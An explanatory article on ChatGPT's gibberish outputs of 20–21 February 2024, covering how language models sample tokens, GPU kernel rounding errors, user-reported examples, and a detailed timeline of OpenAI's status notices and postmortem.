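# ChatGPT's incoherent output of February 2024 and OpenAI's token-sampling explanation

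## How ChatGPT chooses words, one token at a time

On 20 and 21 February 2024, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT answered many users with invented words, mixed languages, repeating loops and rambling prose. In a short account of the incident, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI attributed the problem to an optimization that disrupted the step in which the system picks its next piece of text. The company said that small programs called inference kernels gave incorrect results on certain arrangements of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large AI models.

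ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a mathematical system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In February 2024, free users had GPT-3.5, which was still the only model open to them that April, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI just supercharged ChatGPT with GPT-4 Turbo upgrade* (2024). Paying subscribers had GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had launched as a preview in November 2023. Both models produce text in the same way.

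### From text to token numbers

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. A token is a word, part of a word or a character that the model handles as one unit. In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

Common words usually have a token of their own, while rarer words are split into several. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo all use the same list of roughly 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "antidisestablishmentarianism" split into six of them: "ant" (number 519), "idis" (85342), "establish" (34500), "ment" (479), "arian" (8997) and "ism" (2191). Shorter words can be split too. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) notes that "trumpet" is a single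 token but "flugelhorn" becomes "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn".

A space normally belongs to the token after it, so "world" with a space in front is number 1917, while "World" at the start of a sentence is number 10343. A token without a leading space attaches directly to the text before it. The same list covers other languages, where a token can be smaller than a character. The Japanese character 誕, part of the word for "birthday", takes two tokens. The numbers are only labels, so token 480 is no closer in meaning to token 479 than token 85342 is.

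### From scores to a chosen token

Evan Morikawa, who led the ChatGPT engineering group as the product launched and grew, described the next steps to the newsletter writer Gergely in *Scaling ChatGPT*. The system turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and multiplies those numbers by hundreds of billions of model weights, which are set during training. This produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next.

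Suppose the text so far is "She spread butter on the", and pretend that the list holds only five tokens. The model gives "toast" a logit of 5, "bread" 3, "pan" 2, "roof" 0 and the fragment "ment" −1. (The first four have a leading space; "ment" has none.) Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so they cannot serve as probabilities as they stand. A function called softmax converts them:

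p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. T is the temperature, a setting the operator picks. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. At T = 1, the five exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1, 7.4, 1 and 0.4. They total 177.3, so the probability of "toast" is 148.4/177.3, or 0.837. The other four probabilities are 0.113, 0.042, 0.006 and 0.002.

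The software then samples, which means it chooses the next token at random according to these probabilities. One simple way is to draw a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.837 selects "toast", one from 0.837 to 0.951 selects "bread", and so on, up to numbers above 0.998, which select "ment". If the number is 0.90, the software looks up the text for "bread", sends it to the screen and appends the token to the input. The model then computes new logits for the whole list from "She spread butter on the bread". The process repeats until the software selects a special token that marks the end of the answer.

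Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) write this loop as a product in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The basic loop never revises a token. If the model had drawn "ment", the user would have seen "thement", and the model would have had to continue from there.

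Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. It divides the logits, so raising T from 1 to 2 halves every gap between them, and "toast" goes from being about 400 times as likely as "ment" to only about 20 times as likely. The table gives all the probabilities, and its last two columns add top-p, a filter described below.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 2, top-p 0.9 |
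|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 5 | 0.837 | 0.580 | 0.881 | 0.629 |
| bread | 3 | 0.113 | 0.214 | 0.119 | 0.231 |
| pan | 2 | 0.042 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.140 |
| roof | 0 | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0 | 0 |
| ment | −1 | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 increases the combined chance of "roof" and "ment" about tenfold, from 0.0077 to 0.0765. If every step had these odds, a hundred-token answer would contain on average fewer than one of these tokens at T = 1 and between seven and eight at T = 2. Temperatures below 1 instead concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. A temperature of 0 would require dividing by zero, so by convention it means always choosing the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

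Some randomness in choosing tokens helps a model avoid repeating itself. When Holtzman and colleagues tested different methods on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, those that searched for the most probable text got stuck in repetition, partly because each repeat of a phrase made the next more likely. Sampling from the full list of tokens produced incoherent text. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable but together likely enough to appear regularly. Once a few had appeared, the model was continuing from a strange context and had trouble returning to normal prose.

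Operators therefore often exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 3 and T = 1, the example keeps "toast", "bread" and "pan", with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A fixed k is a problem because the number of suitable next words can range from one to hundreds.

Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", adapts to this. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "toast" has a probability of only 0.837, but adding "bread" brings the total to 0.951, so top-p keeps both. At T = 2, those two total only 0.794, so it also keeps "pan". Both filters use only the probabilities, so either would keep a senseless token with a wrongly high score.

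### Kernels, GPUs and rounding

To compute the logits, a GPU runs a long series of calculations, and a kernel is the program for one of them. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, part of the chipmaker's guide for programmers, defines a kernel as a function that runs on the GPU, and adds that the name is historical. A GPU kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel, the core program that manages a computer. A commenter on *can someone explain to me what went wrong with chatgpt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mixed up the two, guessing that OpenAI meant operating-system kernels adapted for AI. "Inference" means running a trained model to produce output, so an inference kernel is a GPU program that does part of that work.

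A kernel runs as many parallel threads, often millions. The threads form blocks, which the GPU may run in almost any order, so a correct kernel generally cannot rely on one block finishing before another. NVIDIA warns that code that breaks the rules of its programming model can behave differently on different GPUs.

Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums. For each sum, the computer multiplies each of several thousand inputs by its weight and adds up the products. A large model needs more than one GPU. For illustration, a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each would fill 400 gigabytes, but an NVIDIA H100, one of the GPUs that OpenAI used, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Morikawa told Gergely that OpenAI put eight H100s in each machine, with fast links between them.

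Speed is another reason to split the model. Each round of the loop requires reading roughly all the weights, and an H100 can read at most 3.35 terabytes a second. A single GPU, even with enough memory, would spend about 0.12 seconds per token on reading alone. Eight GPUs sharing the weights equally would spend about 0.015 seconds. The time spent reading also explains why OpenAI runs many users' requests through the GPUs together, as a batch. The number of requests in a batch varies with traffic.

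Engineers can divide a matrix multiplication among GPUs in two main ways. Each GPU can compute some of the outputs in full, after which the software only has to place the results side by side. Or each GPU can compute part of every sum, after which the GPUs have to exchange their partial sums and add them together, in an operation usually called AllReduce. *LLM-42* (2026), a paper on making model output repeatable, lists AllReduce and matrix multiplication among the operations whose results can depend on the order of addition.

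Kernels use the same technique within a single GPU. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a kernel that has to add 100 numbers. The kernel can split them into five groups of 20, add up the groups in parallel, and then combine the five subtotals.

Grouping the same numbers differently can change their sum on a computer, even when the hardware works correctly, because the computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. Thinking Machines illustrates this with decimal numbers of three significant digits, where 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Under the same limit, a GPU adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If one GPU holds the 1000 and another holds the two 4s, the second GPU gets 8, and the combined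 total of 1008 rounds to 1010.

Rounding to three digits is close to what real models do. Many run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds 1.00012 to exactly 1, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four open models under twelve setups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, with the weights unchanged. They used greedy decoding, which removes chance from the choice of token, but the answers still diverged. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

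The type of GPU matters because software libraries use different kernels for different chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running seven matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The tests used LayerCast, a method that Yuan and colleagues developed to reduce numerical differences by calculating in a more precise 32-bit format. None of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs, but the differences were at most about five millionths of the scale of the output.

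Thinking Machines repeated one multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU and got exactly the same result each time, so GPUs are not inherently erratic. When a user's answers vary even at temperature 0, it is mainly because other people's traffic changes the batch size, which changes the order in which numbers are added.

Ordinary rounding is also unlikely to produce gibberish. It can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, but in the example from Yuan and colleagues, both "know" and "have" were sensible continuations. Rounding can still seriously affect performance measurements. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups. But for "ment" to rank above "toast" in the butter sentence, the logits would need an error of more than six points, far larger than rounding caused in these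 tests. When OpenAI wrote that its kernels gave "incorrect results", it was presumably describing something worse than these ordinary differences between machines.

### The weights and the software that runs them

The loop does not alter the model weights, a very large file of numbers that can run on different GPUs under different software. This software is called the inference engine. According to *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it loads the weights and splits them across GPUs where necessary ("sharding"), turns prompts into tokens, allocates memory among requests, runs the calculations, passes messages between machines and converts the output back into text.

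All of this code can contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues examined 929 bugs from five engines whose code is public, so the sample excludes private systems such as OpenAI's. More than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash. When the output was wrong, the signs included incoherent meaning, garbled characters and repeated text. A user who sees these has no direct way to tell whether the weights or the engine caused them.

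Trained behaviours and serving faults require different repairs. A trained behaviour is a tendency encoded in the model's weights during training, and it normally appears on any machine that runs the model correctly. A serving fault is an error in the software or hardware that runs the model, so engineers can correct or withdraw the faulty part without retraining the model. OpenAI's account of the February 2024 incident describes a serving fault.

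## What users saw on 20 and 21 February 2024

On Tuesday 20 February, many ChatGPT users began posting its incoherent answers on Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). Complaints were still coming in early on Wednesday. Some answers contained words that do not exist, while others used ordinary words and grammar but made no sense.

### Kinds of output

One user asked for a biography of the Jackson family, the pop musicians, and got an answer full of invented words. *ChatGPT Meltdown Bug* (2024), an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, reproduces part of it. The answer kept the headings and numbered points of a biography, but the English under them got worse. An early point, which says that Tito, La Toya and Rebbie Jackson faced "greater music industry and popular culture hurdles", is more or less understandable. A later one begins "Schwittendly, the sparkle of tourmar".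 The model can produce such words because it assembles rare words from fragments. The spellings quoted here may not be exact, since Know Your Meme's text of another screenshot has "Hanny listeninal" in place of "Happy listening", probably because software misread the image.

Other users got prose in a mock old-fashioned style. One wrote that a chat about Groq, a company that makes AI chips, had turned into "Shakespearean style rants", according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours*. Another had asked for a one-sentence summary of a paragraph and got a long passage full of elaborate words. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT meltdown* (2024), a repost of an article from the news site Mashable, includes a sample in this style, with "sesquipedalian safes", "the consul's cry from the crow's nest" and the word "beatine". Mashable's writer could not find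 "beatine" in the Oxford English Dictionary, but Wiktionary connects it with Beatus of Liébana, a theologian who died in the year 800. Some of the words that looked invented may therefore have been very rare ones.

The most widely shared screenshots mixed Spanish and English. Sean McGuire, an architect, posted them on X, where they received about 192,000 likes in 19 hours. Thalen's *‘Reading this at 2am is scary’* describes one exchange, in which the user asked ChatGPT whether it was having a stroke. The reply contained an apology, an explanation that "the cogs en la tecla might get a bit whimsical" (*tecla* is Spanish for a key on a keyboard), and a promise of answers as clear "como l'eau", which mixes Spanish and French.

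The screenshots do not show how the mixture of Spanish and English started, so it is unclear whether anyone had asked for Spanish. Jeffrey writes in *Forget hallucinations, ChatGPT has developed full blown dementia* that the users who reported the mixture had written only in English. But a commenter on *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that one of the answers starts as perfectly good Spanglish and refers to using Spanish. The apology also mentions "keeping the intertwined Spanglish vibrant", so the mixture had probably gone on for some time before the user complained.

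Loops were the easiest failure to recognise. When a user asked for a synonym for "overgrown", ChatGPT answered that a synonym for "overgrown" is "overgrown" is "overgrown", repeating the word dozens of times. Another answer repeated "It is-and it is" for more than a page. Jeffrey noticed one variation, "and it always is", before the loop resumed. *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (Popular Science, 2024) describes a third case, in which ChatGPT recommended a jazz album and then wrote "Happy listening", with a musical note, more than a dozen times.

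The answers closest to normal prose were in some ways the strangest. When asked "What is a computer?", ChatGPT described "a web of art for the country, a mouse of science" (Griffin, *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users*, 2024). The words are common and the phrases are grammatical, but they do not describe anything. The technology news site 404 Media quoted a similar answer about "the pool to the land to the top of the seam". Sometimes the grammar failed too, and one answer consisted of fragments such as "Drift and milk" (Roach, *ChatGPT shortly devolved into an AI mess*).

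A single answer could move between sense and nonsense more than once. In a recipe for sun-dried tomatoes, a step headed "Utilize as Beloved" included the instruction to "forsake the new fruition morsel". The next lines gave sensible food safety advice, including using clean hands and utensils and letting the tomatoes cool completely. ChatGPT then wished the reader "a conundrum of cook-worthy gallant".

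### An answer about curtains

A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, has an unusually complete record of one failure. A user asked GPT-4 whether sheer curtains could go on top of blackout curtains and pasted in the whole answer, which runs to more than 700 words.

The first 120 words or so are correct and useful. The advice is to use a double rod with the sheer curtains in front, so that the blackout curtains can stay open by day and close at night. The description of a rod "that's inside or on a double curtain rod" is clumsy, but the advice is still easy to follow.

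Clear mistakes begin in the third paragraph, about 150 words in, or roughly 200 tokens. "It's a not a very common setup" is ungrammatical, and the same sentence calls the curtains an appealing element of "window topography", which is nearly the right sort of word but not one a decorator would use. A few lines later, the answer calls the job "a bit of an inverting-the-norm work". It still has a subject and an argument at this point, and its fourth paragraph adds that people normally hang the two layers the other way round, with the sheer curtains nearer the window. Then it drifts into incoherence with "This stylizing of the spots more in your mettle".

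In the fifth paragraph, the answer nearly stops mentioning curtains. The sentences shorten to slogans, such as "A shop stop for trite wares, there are!" and "A roll in wonder and command on ship." This stage takes up about half of the answer. Almost all the words are real, and the tone is still that of cheerful decorating advice. The last line is advice to "cherish a need to feel in what we feel like to see".

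Many other users described answers that started well and then failed. One Reddit user wrote that responses would begin normally and then "devolve into nonsense", according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*. A user on X wrote that an answer "starts off ok but then it gets drunk". The jazz recommendation and the Jackson biography fit this pattern. The passage about computers may fit too, since the quoted part opens with "It does this" and so presumably followed other text. But the "overgrown" answer failed within its first sentence, so a long coherent opening was common but not universal. Any explanation of the fault has to account for answers that stayed correct for a hundred words or more before they failed.

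The curtain user then asked ChatGPT to find where its answer had gone wrong. The reply opened with a normal apology and picked out a phrase from the fourth paragraph, "bespoke part of your room decor". This was a reasonable choice, although the first errors come a paragraph earlier. ChatGPT's explanation for the choice was gibberish. It said that after that phrase "a shimmer of the failed armor sets soon to passage". The reply ended with a long series of thanks and offers of help, including "I hear to serve you!"

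Another user got a similar result after describing the bug to ChatGPT and asking what such a bug is called. The answer began sensibly, suggesting "output degradation" and "failure mode", but then listed possible causes that included "jumbled inceptions" and "affected parts blindness". These replies are further examples of the fault, not evidence of its cause. ChatGPT could locate a bad phrase because the earlier answer was part of its input, but it had no comparable record of what the GPUs had done. For the same reason, its apology for the Spanglish, in which it blamed "the creative process", is not evidence of the cause either.

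Starting a new conversation did not always help. Another user in the forum thread, who had trouble with almost every prompt, opened a new conversation, and within four prompts ChatGPT was listing random pairs of words. A further conversation seemed normal. Nonsense earlier in a chat can encourage more of it, but that is unlikely to be the only cause, because the problem recurred in a new chat.

### Which users had the problem

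Nearly all the accounts that specify a model mention GPT-4, the one for paying subscribers. ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* reported that the issues appeared to be specific to GPT-4 and quoted a user whose GPT-4 conversations had all started to "devolve very quickly into garbage". Thalen and Roach also linked the trouble to GPT-4. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-3.5 was unaffected, which Mashable's writer took as a sign that the bug might affect only paying users.

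The evidence for that is fairly thin. OpenAI's incident notice does not name a model, and subscribers are probably overrepresented on a forum dedicated to ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is broken again and it's being even creepier than usual* reports that the free version worked normally, but the test took place after the trouble seemed to have passed, so it could not show whether free users had been affected.

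At least one business customer complained, in a post on X that Gizmodo cited, that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies, had "lost its mind". This is a single post, but it suggests that the fault reached beyond individual subscriptions.

Roach reported that some users could use ChatGPT without any issue while the complaints were spreading. Roach also tried to reproduce the nonsense on ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan for individuals, but couldn't. Mashable's writer tried and failed too, as did 404 Media on Wednesday morning. These checks are weak evidence about how many users had been affected, because the reporters made them after OpenAI had started its repair.

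Neither OpenAI's notice nor the press coverage gives a figure for the share of users or conversations affected. The Daily Beast wrote that the issue persisted "with the majority of users", but gave no number or source. The share can't be estimated from screenshots, because people post the strangest answers they get rather than the correct ones. News outlets then chose from the same few posts, so the tomatoes and "Happy listening" appear in article after article. The 192,000 likes on McGuire's post don't show how many people had the problem.

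It is unclear whose conversations those were. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024), reprinted from Business Insider, says McGuire had received the replies, but according to Roach, he had gathered other people's screenshots. The quoted wording also varies. The same question from ChatGPT begins "Would it glad your clickies" in Popular Science and "Would it glad your clicklies" in Entrepreneur.

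Some people on X suspected that users had provoked the nonsense. Jeffrey quoted one who asked why nobody posted whole conversations, including any "custom instructions", a setting in which users tell ChatGPT how to answer. OpenAI confirmed that there was a bug, so users' instructions do not explain the whole episode, but it was still fair to question individual screenshots. At least one popular post was a joke. It showed ChatGPT answering a question about sorting a list in Python with a speech of hatred for humanity, taken from "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a short story about a murderous computer. Know Your Meme recorded more than 65,000 likes for the post in 20 hours.

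Some reports may also have described ordinary mistakes. A reader who commented on Jeffrey's article had been planning a trip that night, and ChatGPT counted 32 days in February, then apologised and gave another wrong answer. The bug may have caused this, but language models of the time also made such errors when they were running properly.

### Strokes, dementia and "AI in the room"

Users mostly described the fault as an illness. One asked on Reddit, "Is my GPT having a stroke?" Another compared it to watching someone "slowly lose their mind either from psychosis or dementia", as DailyAI reported in *ChatGPT sprays out weird outputs in strange temporary meltdown* (2024). Dementia also appeared in Jeffrey's headline, although Jeffrey guessed that the cause was a misplaced comma in the code.

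A commenter on Language Log likened the answers to Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder in which people speak fluently and mostly grammatically but make little sense. The comparison describes the curtain answer well, but it doesn't explain how the fault arose, because brain damage and a faulty calculation on a GPU share no mechanism that would help explain one in terms of the other.

Some journalists objected to the medical language at the time. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica suggested that human metaphors for the fault were unhelpful, as Language Log noted. Popular Science argued that explaining glitches through familiar human experiences could do more harm than good. It cited a Stanford analysis of more than 650,000 academic articles from 2007 to 2023, which found a 50% increase in researchers using human pronouns for technology. Myra Cheng, who worked on the analysis, called this a "double-bind"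 because people who build and use language models have to talk about them in human terms, but doing so spreads misleading ideas about what the models can do.

A user who had asked for help with code received a long, mostly nonsensical answer that included the words "Let's keep the line as if AI in the room". On Reddit, the user called it a scary thing to read at two in the morning. The line has no "I" or "you" and does not identify the room, so it does not mean that ChatGPT was there, and there is no good reason to think it meant more than the nonsense around it. Even so, Griffin wrote that ChatGPT was worrying people by suggesting it was in the room with them, and TechRadar described the line as a claim to be there.

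## How long detection, repair and explanation took

OpenAI acknowledged the problem at 15:40 Pacific Standard Time (PST) on Tuesday 20 February 2024 and published its cause about 25 hours later. Most of the exact times come from the company's status page, where it publicly lists faults in its services. The page now shows times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours ahead of PST. The time OpenAI gives for the all-clear conflicts with what people saw on the page that Wednesday, so the table includes both versions.

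| Event | Pacific time | UTC | Time since acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is investigating "unexpected responses" | 20 Feb, 15:40 | 20 Feb, 23:40 | 0 |
| OpenAI has identified the issue | 20 Feb, 15:47 | 20 Feb, 23:47 | 7 min |
| OpenAI is monitoring the situation | 20 Feb, 16:59 | 21 Feb, 00:59 | 79 min |
| ChatGPT is "operating normally" (status page as now stored) | 20 Feb, 23:14 | 21 Feb, 07:14 | 7 h 34 min |
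| ChatGPT is "operating normally" (reports from the day) | 21 Feb, 08:14 | 21 Feb, 16:14 | 16 h 34 min |
| ChatGPT's account on X posts that it should be working again | 21 Feb, 10:30 | 21 Feb, 18:30 | 18 h 50 min |
| OpenAI publishes its postmortem | 21 Feb, 17:02 | 22 Feb, 01:02 | 25 h 22 min |

These are mostly the times of OpenAI's announcements. Engineers may have detected, located, repaired or explained the fault well before the company posted about each step.

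### When the trouble started

The postmortem dates the faulty optimization to 20 February but gives no hour. If that date is in Pacific time, the fault could have gone unacknowledged for up to 15 hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI was more exact about a March 2024 fault that produced repeated responses. Its notice, copied by IsDown, a service that tracks other companies' status pages, gave times for the first case OpenAI had observed and for the fix.

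Users' complaints narrow the range only a little. The earliest dated one is probably a post on X, reproduced by Popular Science, that begins "ChatGPT just broke" and complains of "constantly getting garbage". It is dated 20 February but shows no time. Posts reproduced this way seem to be dated in UTC. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes ‘off the rails’ with gibberish answers* (2024), written on the Wednesday, includes a post dated 22 February that shows OpenAI's postmortem, when it was still the 21st in California. If the "ChatGPT just broke" post is also dated in UTC, the user wrote it before 16:00 PST, at most 20 minutes after OpenAI's first notice and possibly before it. "Constantly" suggests that the user had been having trouble for a while.

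The thread on OpenAI's forum that contains the curtain answer, *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, gives similar evidence. The surviving copy has no posting times, but one user pasted in the 15:47 notice, apparently while it was still the latest. By then, several people had described the fault, and the curtain user had questioned ChatGPT about its failed answer and copied both replies into the forum. Another user wrote of problems "this evening", which fits the eastern United States, where 15:47 PST was 18:47. Some of these failures probably came before 15:40, but the thread doesn't show how long before.

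Other complaints mention times but can't be placed precisely. ITPro quoted a user who said that the trouble had begun "about three hours ago", but the article doesn't give the time of the comment. According to Griffin, the user who found the "AI in the room" answer frightening was reading it at two in the morning. Two in the morning on 21 February was 12:30 PST on 20 February for a user in India, 17:00 PST for one in Paris and 23:00 PST for one in New York. The user could therefore have seen the answer three hours before OpenAI's first notice or more than seven hours after it.

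At least some of the publicity came after OpenAI's first notice. The X post that Gizmodo embedded in its article went up at 17:32 PST, according to the time encoded in the post's ID number. That was nearly two hours after OpenAI acknowledged the problem and 33 minutes after it had moved on to monitoring.

OpenAI's first notice said that the company was investigating "reports of unexpected responses", which suggests that it learned of the fault from users. *Elevated error rate impacting ChatGPT* (2024), an OpenAI notice from two weeks later, describes a kind of fault that software can detect by counting errors and raising an alarm when there are too many. But a page of nonsense usually counts as a success, because the server received a request and returned a complete answer. Still, "investigating reports" is a common phrase in such notices and doesn't rule out an earlier internal alarm.

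### What OpenAI had "identified" after seven minutes

Seven minutes after the first notice, OpenAI posted that it had identified the issue and was fixing it. Engineers may have started working on the problem before that notice, so identifying it may have taken longer.

They may also have found the faulty change before they knew why it failed. If complaints start the same day a team deploys an optimization, the team could check its list of recent changes and identify the optimization as the most likely cause within minutes. If it still has the previous version, it can restore that version without understanding the error.

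Establishing that particular kernels gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations would normally take longer. One way would be to run the same input through the old and new code on different arrangements of GPUs and compare the numbers at each stage to find where they first differ. OpenAI had 25 hours to do such work before it published the postmortem. The postmortem says that the company rolled out its fix "upon identifying the cause", but "the cause" could mean either the optimization or the error inside it. OpenAI may have understood the whole problem by 15:47, but the notice is evidence only that it thought it knew what to fix.

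OpenAI posted the next notice 72 minutes later, at 16:59: "We're continuing to monitor the situation." Companies usually reach this stage after applying a fix, while they check that it works, so OpenAI had probably started to deploy its fix by then. But it didn't mention a fix or any improvement, whereas in the March notice about error rates, it wrote at the same stage that the rates had returned to normal.

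In the 15:47 notice, OpenAI wrote that the issue "is being remediated now", which describes a repair in progress. 404 Media reported that OpenAI had said it "remediated" the issue. There is no published time for the repair's completion.

### Two times for the all-clear

There is strong evidence that OpenAI posted its all-clear at 08:14 PST on Wednesday. Know Your Meme reproduces a screenshot of the original status page, which shows that time beside the words "ChatGPT is operating normally". A user of the social network CounterSocial, ecksmc, copied out the same line. Gizmodo gave the equivalent Eastern time, 11:14 a.m.

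An earlier version of Gizmodo's article, which the business news site Quartz published, notes that the problem appeared to be active on the status page at 8:45 a.m. Eastern (05:45 PST). That was six and a half hours after 07:14 UTC, the time now on the page. Business Today's *ChatGPT has gone mad today* (2024), updated at 09:33 UTC, also described OpenAI as still investigating, although its writer may not have checked the page again just before publication. Griffin's article went online 42 minutes after the 08:14 notice but still quoted "continuing to monitor" as the latest update, presumably because Griffin had written it a little earlier.

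So OpenAI did not post the all-clear at 07:14 UTC. It is unclear why the page now shows that time, but OpenAI may have corrected the entry later to record when ChatGPT recovered rather than when the company announced the recovery. That would make sense if engineers had checked their records and found that the last bad answers came late on Tuesday evening.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have made a mistake when it transferred its old notices to a new system. The web addresses of the February 2024 postmortem and of an unrelated write-up, OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025), contain codes that appear to record when each entry was created. The codes decode to times one minute apart on 25 February 2025, which suggests that OpenAI imported the entries in bulk a year after the incident.

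A general error in converting time zones can't be the explanation, and any mistake would have to affect the all-clear alone, because the three earlier notices from 20 February have the right times. The March notice about error rates is also correct. IsDown's *Elevated error rate impacting ChatGPT* (2024), an outside copy, has the same three times as OpenAI's page.

The two times are exactly nine hours apart, which slightly favours a mistake. If OpenAI had replaced the time of the notice with the true time of recovery, the chance of both falling at 14 minutes past the hour would be only about one in 60. Ordinary slips could produce a nine-hour gap. For example, 07:14 UTC is 8:14 a.m. in central Europe, so someone may have entered 08:14 under the wrong time zone. It is also 11:14 p.m. in California, and the original notice went up at 11:14 a.m. in New York. But a person correcting the entry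 might have changed only the hour. Neither a correction nor a transfer error is established.

Even the correct time of the notice would not establish when the gibberish stopped. The forum user whose third conversation seemed normal reported this before anyone had pasted the 15:47 notice into the thread, but may have reached machines without the fault or been lucky. Gizmodo had no trouble with ChatGPT on Wednesday morning but noted that complaints had still been coming in early that day. Some of those could have been about answers from the night before.

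According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT's official X account announced at 10:30 PST on Wednesday that it "went a little off the rails yesterday" but should be working again. The word "yesterday" fits a recovery on Tuesday night, as the stored time would imply. But the post was joking, and its writer could have said "yesterday" just because the trouble had started on Tuesday.

### Reports of four, 16 and 18 hours

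Because the incident's start and end are both uncertain, press figures for its length vary widely, and some are wrong. Know Your Meme says OpenAI resolved the issue within four and a half hours, at 8:14 p.m. on Tuesday. The screenshot on the same page shows 08:14 on 21 February, so the writer evidently mistook a morning time for an evening one.

The news agency AFP's report, published by Inquirer as *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024), correctly said that more than 16 hours passed before OpenAI updated the page to say that ChatGPT was operating normally. The first notice and the 08:14 one were 16 hours and 34 minutes apart. The Malaysian site SAYS used the same figure for how long the nonsense lasted, in its headline *ChatGPT Mysteriously Spews Nonsense For Over 16 Hours* (2024). The nonsense may have ended sooner, because the time before an all-clear includes any period in which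 the company is checking a repair that already works. SAYS also dated the users' reports to 22 February, two days after they began.

A figure of 18 hours also circulated. Eighteen hours after OpenAI's first notice was 09:40 PST on Wednesday, nearly an hour and a half after the all-clear and 50 minutes before the post on X. The figure would be correct if the fault had begun at 14:14 PST on Tuesday and lasted until the all-clear, but there is no good evidence for either. ForkLog's *Users Report Nonsensical Responses from ChatGPT* dates the start of the trouble to the evening of 21 February, a day late.

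The public times don't set a firm minimum or maximum for how long the fault lasted. It may have lasted less than 16 hours if the repair worked on Tuesday evening, or more if it began long before OpenAI acknowledged it.

### A day without an explanation

OpenAI published the cause 8 hours and 48 minutes after it had announced that ChatGPT was working again. Until then, users had only a few short notices, none of which gave a reason. When journalists asked for more, OpenAI referred Popular Science and AFP to the status page, and Fast Company reported that the company declined to expand on it.

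The delay would have mattered most to people who had to decide whether to rely on ChatGPT that day. From an all-clear, they could learn that answers should be normal again, but not whether the problem could recur the next time OpenAI changed its software, or which of their earlier answers might be wrong. An answer like the one about curtains is easy to reject by its fifth paragraph, but someone who had copied only the third paragraph might have missed the problem.

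The explanation was also slow to reach some readers. Early on 23 February, the Inquirer, a newspaper in the Philippines, ran AFP's report, which still said that OpenAI had not explained what went wrong. By then, the postmortem had been on the status page for more than 20 hours.

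## What OpenAI's explanation says and what it leaves out

OpenAI explained the incident in seven sentences, or 107 words. It blamed a change it had made to its system, described in general terms how language models generate text, and gave the technical cause in one sentence about kernels and GPUs.

### The "optimization to the user experience"

OpenAI wrote that "an optimization to the user experience" had introduced the bug. The phrase probably refers to speed, since a change to menus or buttons would not make a GPU miscalculate. Morikawa, the engineering leader, used "user experience" in this sense in the interview with Gergely, explaining that every gain in computing power or bandwidth directly affected it. According to Morikawa, the main limit on ChatGPT's response time was how quickly the GPUs could produce one token after another. Engineers who wanted ChatGPT to respond faster therefore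 had good reason to change the kernels or the way they ran.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's engineers wrote new kernels with a mistake that appeared only on some GPUs, or ran the old kernels on a new arrangement of GPUs and exposed a mistake that was already there. A commenter on Language Log passed on a theory of the second kind, in which the code divided by the wrong quantity but happened to get the right answer until the number of GPUs changed.

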